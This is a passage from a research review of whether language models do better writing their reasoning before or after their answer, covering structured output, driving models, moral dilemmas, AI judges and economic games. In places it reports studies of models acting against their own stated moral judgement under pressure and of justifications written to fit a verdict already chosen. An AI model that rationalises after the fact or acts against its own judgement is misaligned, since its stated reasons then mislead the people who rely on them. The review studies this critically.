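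The size of the gain depended on what the constraint enforced. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter when it reasoned freely and then wrote a small JSON answer. Enforcing only the JSON format did not change the score. Also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%, partly by repairing answers such as "H E N E". Because that rule supplies the length of the answer, the gain does not come from formatting alone.

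Other gains came from making the output parseable. Only 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's unconstrained JSON responses on GSM8K parsed, and its accuracy was zero. With constrained decoding, its accuracy was 86.7%. Nguyen and colleagues counted a response as a failure even if it contained valid JSON inside code-block markers, while Lee and colleagues searched unparsed responses for an answer. The stricter scoring favors constrained decoding, which may be why one group found that it helped and the other that it hurt slightly.

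Matching the prompts did not make JSON as good as free reasoning for every model. With constraints on, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside the JSON record and 71.0% when it reasoned before writing the record. That test's prompt had no worked example. Kurt used a prompt with one and got 77% from the same model on the same task, with reasoning inside the record. The 2.0% and 77% results used the same order, so a gap of 75 points can arise without changing it.

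### Names as a confound

Castillo's fix renamed a field to change its position. Le's experiment kept the fields in the same order and showed that names can matter on their own. On GSM8K, the longer name for the reasoning field raised accuracy for five models and lowered it for two. All seven changes were larger than chance would explain.

The effect of the field name also depended on the rest of the prompt and on how the software chose tokens. Llama-3.2-3B did worse when the instruction to work step by step appeared only in the field name, but gained 8 points when the prompt also contained it. The new name raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, by 6 points when the software always chose the most probable token, but lowered it by 13 when the software chose partly at random. On a harder set of mathematics problems, most effects of the name were too small to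 distinguish from chance.

Le did not test field order. But these swings are as large as many reported format effects, so an experimenter who renames a field to move it makes two changes that could each affect the result.

### Controls for a test of order

A clean test changes the position of the two fields and nothing else. Each of the following could otherwise produce a difference that looks like an order effect:

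| What might differ | Control |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Use the same wording, and change only the order in which the prompt and any worked examples show the fields. |
| Field names | Keep the names and descriptions identical. |
| Order actually written | Check the raw text of each response, because software may reorder the fields. |
| Decoding constraint | Enforce the same rules in both orders, and allow every acceptable action. |
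| Token limit | Set it high enough that no response is cut off. |
| Reasoning outside the record | Turn off the thinking trace where possible, and allow no prose before the record. |
| Reading the action | Use one parser for both orders, and count unreadable records separately from wrong actions. |
| Random variation | Run each request several times in each order, and compare the orders request by request. |

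The token limit affects the two orders differently, which makes it easy to overlook. If a response is cut off in the action-first order, the scaffold loses part of the rationale but still has the action. In the rationale-first order, it may lose the action, and the experimenter may then record a wrong decision when the model only ran out of tokens.

Repeated runs with the fields in the same order show how much decisions vary without any swap. If an agent changes its decision on 8% of refund requests when a developer runs the same prompt twice, and also on 8% when the fields switch places, the swap has had no visible effect. Testing several wordings of the prompt is also useful, because Tam and colleagues saw a 29-point spread across theirs.

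An experimenter can measure the effects of format and order together by running all four combinations: free text and JSON, each with the reasons first and with the action first. The results give values for both brackets of the equation above and show whether the two effects interact. For example, putting the action first might lower the score by 12 points in free text but only 3 in JSON if the model was already writing very little in its JSON rationale.

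Separating the content of the reasons from the extra computation takes a further condition, such as the padding in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*

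## Order and accuracy when there is a right answer

When a question has a correct answer, we can measure whether a model is more accurate when it answers before or after justifying its answer. Neither order is more accurate on every task. Answering first can reduce a model's accuracy by more than half on arithmetic, but it has made models slightly more accurate on several tasks with images.

One possible explanation is that a rationale helps when the answer takes several steps to work out, and hurts when the model could read the answer directly from its input, because the extra text then only adds mistakes. A refund agent may face both kinds of question. It has to count the days since delivery, compare the total with the limit and check for an exception to apply the 30-day rule, but it may need only the customer's photo to judge whether it shows a cracked earpiece.

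### Swapping two JSON fields

Singh, in *Order of fields in Structured output can hurt LLMs output*, asked two OpenAI models for a JSON record with a "reasoning" field and an "answer" field, in both orders. The names of the fields stayed the same. These are the results for prompts without worked examples:

| Task and model | Questions (approximate) | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
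| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 94.2% | 31.8% |
| Last Letter, GPT-4o-mini | 150 | 90.0% | 2.7% |
| Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 79.7% | 14.2% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o | 1,300 | 95.8% | 53.8% |

The question counts are estimated from the widths of Singh's confidence intervals. Adding worked examples with fields in the same order raised GPT-4o-mini's answer-first scores by only two to three points. The losses are about as large as the one Yu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B on arithmetic.

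The models Singh tested date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested 13 models with their built-in reasoning switched off, comparing a plain request for an answer with a request for an answer followed by a justification. Models asked to justify their answers afterwards still did poorly on GSM8K: Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.3%, GPT-5.4 Mini 53.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 49.9%. The main tests had no reasoning-first condition, so they do not show how much accuracy these models lose by answering immediately.

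In the same tests, asking a model to give reasons after its answer usually made the answer slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose in 99 of 117 combinations of model and task. The average relative gain of 15.6% looks large partly because many scores started very low. For example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.4% to 10.7% on one set of competition problems. On GSM8K, the three commercial models' scores changed by −0.3, +0.4 and +1.0 points. Asking for a justification after the answer also worked slightly better than asking for a summary or a confidence rating there. On graduate-level science questions, the average score was 35.9% with a justification, 32.6% with a summary and 34.5% with a confidence rating. So the request for a justification has some effect of its own, but it recovers very little of the accuracy a model loses on arithmetic by answering first.

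A model can also commit to an answer too early within its reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4 to 13 points higher on logic puzzles with a required format than in free text. In free text, the models tended to start with a table and fill it in before working through the clues. A JSON reasoning field made them go through the clues in sequence. The study didn't swap the order of the reasoning and answer fields, but it suggests that newer models can still do worse when they write a conclusion too soon.

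The blog post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* found almost no difference on another kind of task. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the "mini" version of each had to name the style of a painting. Their scores ranged from 42% to 52%, and swapping the fields changed each score by less than two points. Two models did slightly better with the answer first and two with the reasoning first.

Another version of the task required more steps. The model had to identify the style, look up its number i, and choose the string with exactly i + 2 letters from a list. GPT-4.1 mini scored 3.9% with the answer first and 10.2% with the reasoning first, as expected if reasoning helps with extra steps. The other three models' scores again changed by less than two points. But no model scored above 10.2% on this version, although the same models could name the style more than 40% of the time. They probably failed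 at counting letters whether the answer or the reasoning came first, which would leave little room for an order effect. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

### The car-wash study

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, studied a single question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In Jo's earlier study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always recommended walking without special instructions. It recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials when a short prompt told it to go through the situation, the task, the action and the result in turn.

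The follow-up used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its thinking mode off. With the same short prompt, the model was right in all 20 trials of one run and all 100 of a second. Jo also placed the four-part instruction inside a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long. With this longer prompt, the model was right in none of 20 trials for one job candidate's profile and 6 of 20 for another's.

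Jo concludes that the long prompt made the model state its conclusion before reasoning, which removed the benefit of the four steps. The main evidence is one response from a separate manual test. In that response, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That response is a clear example of the problem, but the experiment doesn't show that order caused the failures. The long prompt also gave the model a persona, asked for most answers to be 30 to 60 words and added rules about quoting numbers. It told the model to lead with specifics, which isn't the same as putting the conclusion first. Changing only the candidate's profile raised the score from 0% to 30%, which a difference in order doesn't obviously explain.

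In the condition where the model was always wrong, no response mentioned the need to bring the car, which also fits poorly with Jo's explanation. If the model had reasoned properly after a premature answer, some responses should have mentioned the problem, as the one in the manual test did. The persona or the word limit may have left the responses with little reasoning of any kind. A better test would keep the short prompt and ask for the recommendation either before or after the four steps.

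### Holding back an answer

Diffusion models allow a more precise experiment, because software can delay when a token is generated without changing where it appears in the text. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. Each model had 280 blank positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer. When the models could fill the positions in any order, they settled on an answer very early, even though it came last in the text.

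The researchers then kept the answer position blank until about halfway through the process. As a control, they instead delayed one reasoning token that would otherwise have settled at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

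Delaying the answer raised accuracy by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points over the control. The prompt wording, layout and amount of computation stayed the same, so this is good evidence that settling on an arithmetic answer before reasoning lowers accuracy. It also suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, since the extra computation was available in every condition.

A test on ordinary free-form answers to 1,069 GSM8K questions supports the same conclusion. Making the model settle its text roughly from left to right raised accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. The change corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that had settled before the reasoning, but only 16.4% of the other wrong answers.

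*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested models on fact-checking, using 500 real-world claims. Models received each claim with the relevant evidence and returned a verdict, supported or refuted, and a short justification. Swapping the order of the verdict and justification made little difference to accuracy. With the justification first, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 69.7% to 72.5% and LLaDA-8B from 86.2% to 89.0%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 89.5% to 88.0%. Qwen3-8B had its thinking mode on, so it could reason before writing either field.

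LLaDA fixed its verdict within the first few steps in both orders. Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had written a set share of the justification. Requiring 25% changed almost nothing, because the model mostly wrote JSON punctuation in that portion. Accuracy fell to 79.2% when the required share was 50% and to 71.9% when it was 90%. The model's verdict was often right early on but became wrong as it wrote more of the justification.

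LLaDA-8B therefore gained 3.3 points on arithmetic and lost 7 on fact-checking when it had to wait until about halfway to answer. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the space for reasoning (280 tokens in one and about 48 in the other). But the proposed explanation predicts this contrast, because an arithmetic answer depends on intermediate results, while a verdict on a claim may follow almost directly from evidence in the prompt.

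Devasier also measured how much the quality of a justification matters. Given justifications written by human annotators, LLaDA chose the right verdict 97.1% of the time. Given ones that it had itself written around a wrong verdict, it was right 57.3% of the time. These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a rationale must be to be worth writing first. Let d be the accuracy of a direct answer, g the accuracy after a good rationale, b the accuracy after a bad one, and q the share of rationales that are good. Writing the rationale first raises accuracy if

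q × g + (1 − q) × b > d, or q > (d − b) / (g − b).

With Devasier's figures, and 86.2% as the accuracy of a direct verdict, the threshold is

(86.2 − 57.3) / (97.1 − 57.3) = 28.9 / 39.8 ≈ 0.73.

LLaDA's justifications would have to be as good as the human ones about 73% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because 44% of the "bad" justifications argued for the correct verdict, and b would be lower if all of them were bad. For a model that could answer directly only 60% of the time, the threshold would be about 7%. So a rationale that is wrong fairly often can still help a model that answers badly without it, though it can hurt a model that already answers well.

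### Driving and robot models

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* contains the most detailed evidence for putting the action first. In its main experiments, researchers at the carmaker Li Auto tested models that make driving decisions from camera images. One task, with about 5,000 test cases, was to choose a direction in an underground car park. Its score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and penalizes both wrong choices and missed ones. The other task, with about 16,000 test cases, was to predict the car's path. Its score is the average distance in meters from the correct path.

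The table shows the results for the strongest model in the study. The improved rationale is a shorter version that keeps only the details relevant to the decision.

| Training | Order in use | Navigation F1 | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | Action only | 73.49% | 1.82 m |
| Rationale first | Rationale first | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Action first | Action first | 74.50% | 1.80 m |
| Half in each order | Rationale first | 71.71% | 1.87 m |
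| Half in each order | Action first | 74.04% | 1.83 m |
| Improved rationale first | Rationale first | 73.85% | 1.74 m |

In the main comparison, one model scored 74.50% and the other 72.14%. The two models also had different training, which could explain the 2.36-point gap.

The model with mixed training gives a cleaner comparison because it had practiced both orders equally and the researchers changed only the order they asked it to write in. It scored 2.33 points higher with the action first, almost the same gap as between the separately trained models. The reported standard deviation is 0.10 points, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. The paper also mentions a test in which a model trained only on the rationale-first order writes its action first, but it gives no results for it.

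Action-first training also beat training with no rationale by about one point, which suggests that learning to write explanations improved the model's choice of actions. Training on improved rationales, still written before the action, recovered most of the loss on navigation and gave the best path predictions of all, at 1.74 meters. The original rationales mentioned an average of 4.2 irrelevant features of the scene, and 85% of them included generic safety advice. The improved ones mentioned 0.3 irrelevant features and gave no such advice. Part of the loss from writing reasons first therefore came from the poor quality of the original rationales, which complicates the case for putting the action first. The paper does not report an action-first model trained on the improved rationales, which would be the fairest comparison.

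Whether a rationale helped at all depended on how much training the model already had:

| Model's training before the driving task | Navigation F1, no rationale | Navigation F1, rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic matching of images and text | 63.73% | 68.89% |
| Plus general driving data | 70.40% | 69.13% |
| Plus traffic signs and markings | 73.49% | 72.14% |

The weakest model gained about five points from writing a rationale first, while the two stronger ones each lost a little over one point. All three had the same architecture and did the same task. The extra training raised scores by almost ten points without a rationale, but by only about three with the rationale first.

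In the robot experiment, the model OpenVLA performed 90 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, such as picking up a book and placing it on a shelf. It succeeded in 67.1% of trials when it wrote the rationale first and 69.2% when it wrote the action first. A published baseline without rationales succeeded in 62.0%. Each task had ten trials, so the difference between the two orders is about 19 trials in 900. The paper reports a standard deviation below 0.5 points. As with the main driving result, the two versions were trained differently, and this experiment had no mixed-training model to separate the effect of training from the effect of order.

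### Following a wrong rationale

To test whether the driving model's action depends on the rationale, the researchers replaced every rationale with the same text, a description of an exit sign on the right followed by the conclusion that the car should turn right. They left the images and the model unchanged. Navigation F1 fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

To test whether the model was merely copying the words "turn right," they took the model's own rationale for each image and reversed the direction words, so that a sign for a left turn led to a decision to turn right. F1 fell to 16.80%. The paper takes this as evidence that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning and does not just match words.

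But the altered rationales still explicitly stated a decision, and a model that copied it would fail both tests. In the paper's examples, the original rationales end with a sentence naming the direction to take, so the model has already written the action once before it reaches the action field. The tests show that the model rarely overrides a decision written in its rationale, even when the image contradicts it, but not how much the reasons before that decision matter. The researchers could have tested this by corrupting the description of the scene and removing the sentence that states the direction.

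The effect was much smaller for path prediction, where the fixed text raised the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 meters. Specifying five points on a road in a short text is harder than naming a turn. Replacing the rationale with meaningless padding reduced the average log-probability of the correct decision by 1.81 for navigation (a factor of about six in probability, if the paper uses natural logarithms) but by only 0.09 for paths.

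### Choosing a true statement about an image

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) describes an entry to a competition on images of everyday life in Arab countries. Each item has an image and three plausible statements, one of which is true. Hoque and Hossain asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose the true statement and explain the choice, and tested both choosing first and explaining first.

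With the answer first, the error rate on 500 items fell from 9.2% to 5.0%. Of the 39 choices that changed, 29 went from wrong to right, 8 went from right to wrong, and 2 went from one wrong choice to another. If a change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split as uneven as 29 to 8 would occur less than once in a thousand times. For a smaller version of the model, with 3 billion parameters, the error rate fell from 14.2% to 8.2%, with 44 errors corrected and 14 introduced.

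Hoque and Hossain put the answer first so that the model's own text about a false statement could not influence its choice. This order may also have corrected some errors for another reason, because a model that reasons first can reach its length limit before it answers. When they repeated the test with another model, InternVL2-8B, 16 of its 500 reasoning-first responses ended without an answer. Leaving those out lowered its error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%, so unfinished responses explain little of that model's result. The researchers did not save the full responses from the Qwen models, so nobody can check how many of the 29 corrections were of unfinished responses.

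They also varied the kind of explanation they requested. Asking the model to check color, shape and context gave an error rate of 4.2%, while asking it to rule out the statements one by one gave 5.6%. Since the explanation always came after the answer, the difference must come from the wording of the request, the same kind of effect that Sin and colleagues measured.

Two video models also did better when they answered first. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Video-R1 with no further training, changing only the requested order:

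| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasons first | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer first | Video-R1, reasons first | Video-R1, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVU | 61.6% | 63.8% | 59.2% | 63.0% |
| VSI-Bench | 32.4% | 35.3% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| VideoMME | 50.9% | 54.5% | 51.0% | 55.1% |

All six comparisons favor answering first, by one to four points, even for Video-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its multi-step reasoning. But the paper doesn't report margins of error for these scores or how many responses ended without an answer. If 3% of the reasoning-first responses ended early, as with InternVL2, that alone could account for much of the gap.

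### Does the number of steps explain the difference?

The explanation fits the largest effects well. Answering first lowered accuracy by tens of points on tasks that need intermediate results, such as doing sums, joining letters or tracking swaps. Most of the gains from answering first were on tasks where the model could find the answer in an image without calculating.

The threshold above explains the results better than the task or the use of images does. Whether a rationale helps depends on how well the model answers directly, compared with how reliable its written reasons are. The order of the fields made almost no difference to naming a painting's style, while answering after the rationale lowered accuracy in the fact-checking experiment, which used only text. On the same driving task, a rationale helped the weakest model but lowered the accuracy of stronger ones, and a better rationale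 removed most of the loss for the strongest. The number of steps matters because more steps make direct answers worse, and poor vision can do the same.

The robot result fits this account, even though putting a book on a shelf takes many steps. The model chooses one small movement at a time, and the current camera image may be enough to choose the next one. The video results are harder to explain this way. VSI-Bench includes counting objects and estimating distances, and MMVU requires specialist knowledge, so reasoning first would seem to help on both. Either these models' written reasons contain too many errors, or something else, such as missing answers, lowered their reasoning-first scores.

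A direct test would give one model the same problems as text and as images, in one-step and multi-step versions, with the reasons written before the answer and after it. The harder painting task comes closest, but it was too difficult for the models to produce informative results. Testing larger models would also help, because the models that showed the clearest gains from answering first all have about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model should make fewer mistakes when describing an image, which favors writing the reasons first, but it should also need the description less.

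## Order and choices that rest on judgement

The shop's policy in the headphones example allows exceptions for faulty goods, but it doesn't specify how much proof a customer needs. Two careful employees could decide the request differently without either making a mistake. If swapping the fields changes what an agent does in a case like this, the change doesn't make the decision more or less correct.

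Researchers can still measure how much an agent's choices change with the order. Some also compare the choices made under each order with a substitute for the missing answer key, such as the decisions of human annotators or the majority vote of stronger models. Which order scores better can depend on the substitute used.

### Whom a self-driving car should save

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups contain one to five people and may differ in age, gender, fitness or social status, so a model might have to choose between one doctor and five criminals. The study prompted the model either to think step by step and then decide, or to decide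 and then give its reasoning.

The researchers measured the decisions with a score called UTILITY, which covers only dilemmas where the groups differ in size. The score is the number of extra lives the model saved, divided by the number of extra lives it could have saved. In a choice between one person and five, saving the five scores 1 and saving the one scores 0. A model that picked at random would average about 0.5.

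To measure the reasons, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort them into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, which means that they appeal to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society. The other eight are deontological, which means that they appeal to rules or duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The second score is

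CDGAP = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons.

It runs from −1, if every reason is deontological, to +1, if every reason is consequentialist. These are the averages over all the models:

| Measure | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| UTILITY | 0.792 | 0.641 |
| CDGAP | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Share of consequentialist reasons implied by CDGAP | 53% | 62% |

Both differences went in the same direction in dilemmas about age, gender, fitness and social status. Reasons written before the choice were more deontological than those written after it, but on average they still leaned very slightly towards consequentialism, although the paper's abstract describes them as mainly deontological.

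The models saved the larger group more often when they wrote fewer consequentialist reasons, even though saving more people looks like the consequentialist choice. Both results can hold because a consequentialist reason need not favor the larger group. A model might save one doctor instead of five criminals because the doctor will help more people in future. That reason is consequentialist, but the choice has a UTILITY of 0. Another model might save the five because every life has equal value, which is a deontological reason for a choice with a UTILITY of 1. Models that appealed to equality more often did save larger groups more often. The two averages also cover partly different choices, because CDGAP includes dilemmas with groups of equal size and UTILITY leaves them out.

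Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that decides first relies more on associations it learned in training, such as those between types of people and their worth, and then builds an outcome-based justification. The experiment doesn't test this. The decision-first score is closer to 0.5, so the models may instead have chosen more randomly, or favored whichever group the prompt listed first. If the suggestion is right, replacing a doctor with a criminal while keeping the group sizes fixed should change more decisions when the model decides first than when it reasons first.

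Refusals may also have contributed. When a model refused or used the wrong format, the researchers asked again, for up to ten attempts in total. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, but they may have refused different dilemmas in the two orders.

The reasons were more closely correlated with UTILITY when the models wrote them before choosing. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that such reasons reflect the decision more faithfully, but note that they cannot establish causality. The correlations compare whole models, so they show that a model that often appeals to equality also tends to save larger groups, but not that it does both in the same dilemmas. The researchers checked Gemini's sorting by hand only on responses that gave the reasons first, so its accuracy on explanations written after the choice is unknown.

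These results don't make either order morally better. Someone who thinks the larger group should take priority would prefer the models that reasoned first, but someone who would toss a coin to give both groups an equal chance would not.

### Moral verdicts from newer models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five more recent models on 100 moral scenarios, with thinking mode on and off. In both conditions, the models returned a JSON record with the verdict before the reasons. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a thinking trace before the record, not of putting the reasons before the verdict within it.

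| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdicts that changed | Ethical labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The ethical label is the theory the model said it had applied, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. Madur concludes that thinking changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict. But the model had six labels to choose from and only two verdicts, so the label could more easily change by chance. When Madur ran the same setup three times, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and the label on 4 to 22. Madur compared majority votes from the three runs, but much of what the table shows could still be this ordinary variation.

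Many of the scenarios were also easy. All five models agreed on 79 of them with thinking off. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed with thinking off, and 6.7 with thinking on. Madur chose these 21 because the models had disagreed on them, so some of the rise would probably have happened by chance. The rise was also no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

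A test of field order would have the same problem if most of its cases were easy. An agent that always refuses refunds after a year and always grants them after a day will do so in either order. An effect is more likely to show up in cases like the headphones, where the model might grant or refuse the refund.

Reasoning before a moral choice also adds computation, and *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the effects of the two. It studied models that act against their own moral judgement under pressure. The models had up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. In both models that had the problem, reasoning brought the action closer to the model's own judgement than restating did. For one of them, OLMo-3, reasoning lowered the rate of norm-breaking choices by about 32 percentage points compared with restating.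 Just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect of reasoning.

This is good evidence that the content of moral reasoning can affect an action. However, OLMo-3 finished its reasoning within the token limit only 8% of the time, so the researchers usually had to force a decision before it finished. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, the decision changed in four, and not always in the same direction. Reasoning also reduced norm-breaking choices in scenarios without pressure, so it does more than correct for pressure.

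Some studies of moral judgement ask for the verdict first without testing whether the order matters. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) instructed models to reason in English or Chinese and then judge whether someone had behaved badly in a personal conflict. Its JSON format puts "judgment" before "explanation". A model without a thinking trace would therefore have given its judgement before writing any reasoning in either language.

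### Scores and verdicts from AI judges

Developers often use one language model to evaluate the output of another. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked several older GPT models to rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 to 10, where a higher score meant more serious problems, such as repetition or contradictions. The models returned a JSON record with a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score. Each average comes from ten trials per set of dialogues:

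| Model | Score alone | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| gpt-4-1106 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

Putting the reasons before the score raised the score gpt-4-0613 gave by about two points, but made almost no difference with the later version, gpt-4-1106. If a company sent every conversation with a score of 5 or more to a human reviewer, the average set of dialogues scored by the older version would go to a reviewer only when the reasons came first.

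Asking gpt-4-0613 for reasons after the score hardly changed its ratings, so most of its two-point rise comes from putting the reasons first. Asking for reasons after the score raised gpt-4-1106's ratings by almost a point, but lowered them from 8.18 to 7.55 when the prompt showed an example record instead of describing the format.

According to Chen and colleagues, gpt-4-0613 gave similar reasons in both orders even though the scores differed. Someone reading only the reasons might not notice that the order had made the rating harsher.

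The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt, which included rules such as giving more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. Perhaps a written list of problems made the rule about counting them easier to apply. Chen and colleagues conclude that writing the reasons first produces more comprehensive evaluations, but they did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the higher scores could be too harsh.

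Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used OLMo2-32B to rate short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. The prompts they adapted asked for an explanation before the score, but the model agreed more closely with human annotators when asked for the score first. In that order, kappa (0 is agreement no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for whether the text covered an assigned topic.

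Macocco and colleagues give no kappa for the explanation-first order, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They did the annotation themselves, and they also had a practical reason to prefer the new order, because it cut each rating from about 150 tokens to 10.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller comparison, in which judges wrote a critique before their verdict, after it or not at all. They decided whether an answer to a medical or scientific question met a given criterion, and the majority vote of three stronger models served as the answer key. The verdict-first order was the most accurate in five of eight settings. Compared with the critique-first order, it made the judges more likely to say that an answer met the criterion, whether or not the answer key agreed. A refund agent with the same tendency would approve more exceptions,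 both deserved and undeserved. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the shop weighs wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals.

The critique also supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first, in seven of eight settings. This is unsurprising, since a model that has already given its verdict can write a critique to fit it. Verdict-first judges were also the least likely to change their verdicts when the instructions became stricter or more lenient, again in seven of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues count this as robustness, but a shop that tells its agent to be stricter presumably wants some decisions to change.

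Zhang and colleagues then used the judges' verdicts to train other models. The verdict-first order gave the best results in 12 of 16 comparisons, mostly when the judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Trained with that judge, one model scored 0.346 on science questions when the verdict came first and 0.302 when the critique came first. With the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, it scored 0.334 in both orders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique may mislead a weaker judge, which fits the earlier finding that a bad rationale can be worse than none. GPT-OSS-20B is also a reasoning model, so the order of the fields may affect it less.

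Removing the explanation can make a judge less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges normally explained their reasoning before giving a verdict. When they were told to give only the verdict, the judges became less consistent on both easy and hard questions. One measure was whether a judge preferred the same answer when it scored two answers separately as when it compared them directly. Zhang and colleagues measured consistency by asking the same question again, and found that judges who gave only a verdict were the most likely to repeat it. Both findings can hold, because a judge may repeat its verdict on an identical question but change it when the question takes another form. The 2025 study didn't test explanations given after the verdict, so it doesn't show which order is more consistent.

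Software can also force a verdict before the model would otherwise give one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied model judges that compare two responses. Many evaluation programs take the verdict from the judge's first token, as constrained decoding does when the verdict field comes first. But three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to choose immediately on these pairs, they mostly picked whichever response came first in the prompt. Across all the judges, swapping the order of the two responses reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% of verdicts reached after writing freely.

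In seven of the ten conditions, forcing the verdict changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss a large change in how the judge chooses. Even when the judges did begin with a verdict, they reasoned their way to the opposite one on up to 5.5% of pairs, and a verdict-first record would keep the earlier choice.

### Reasoning and cooperation in economic games

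Economic games test choices between a player's own interest and the interests of a group. In the version that Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave to GPT-4o, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common project. The project doubles all contributions and divides the total equally. If k of the other three players contribute, a player receives

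50 × (k + 1) points for contributing, or 100 + 50 × k points for keeping.

Keeping always pays 50 points more. But if everyone contributes, each player gets 200 points, and if nobody does, each gets 100.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, and in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. This comparison of reasoning with no reasoning does not test the effect of order. Testing that would require a third condition, in which the model chose first and then wrote the 15 steps.

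The two conditions also differed in format. In the step-by-step trials, the researchers required JSON with a "reasoning" list followed by a "conclusion", and repeated the request until the list had the right length. In the other trials, the model answered in plain text. The steps themselves could also influence the choice. In one five-step trial, for example, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

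Li and Shirado also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies, using the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, a similar game for two players:

| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in public goods game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
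| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

The first three rows compare models with different training, which could explain some of the difference. The Claude row compares the same model with a setting off and on, and cooperation fell by only six and four points.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a 15-round game whose seven players could also reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens a round and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. But when the researchers raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6. The high-effort contributions varied widely, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning increases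 cooperation, though it does count against a general rule that more reasoning reduces it.

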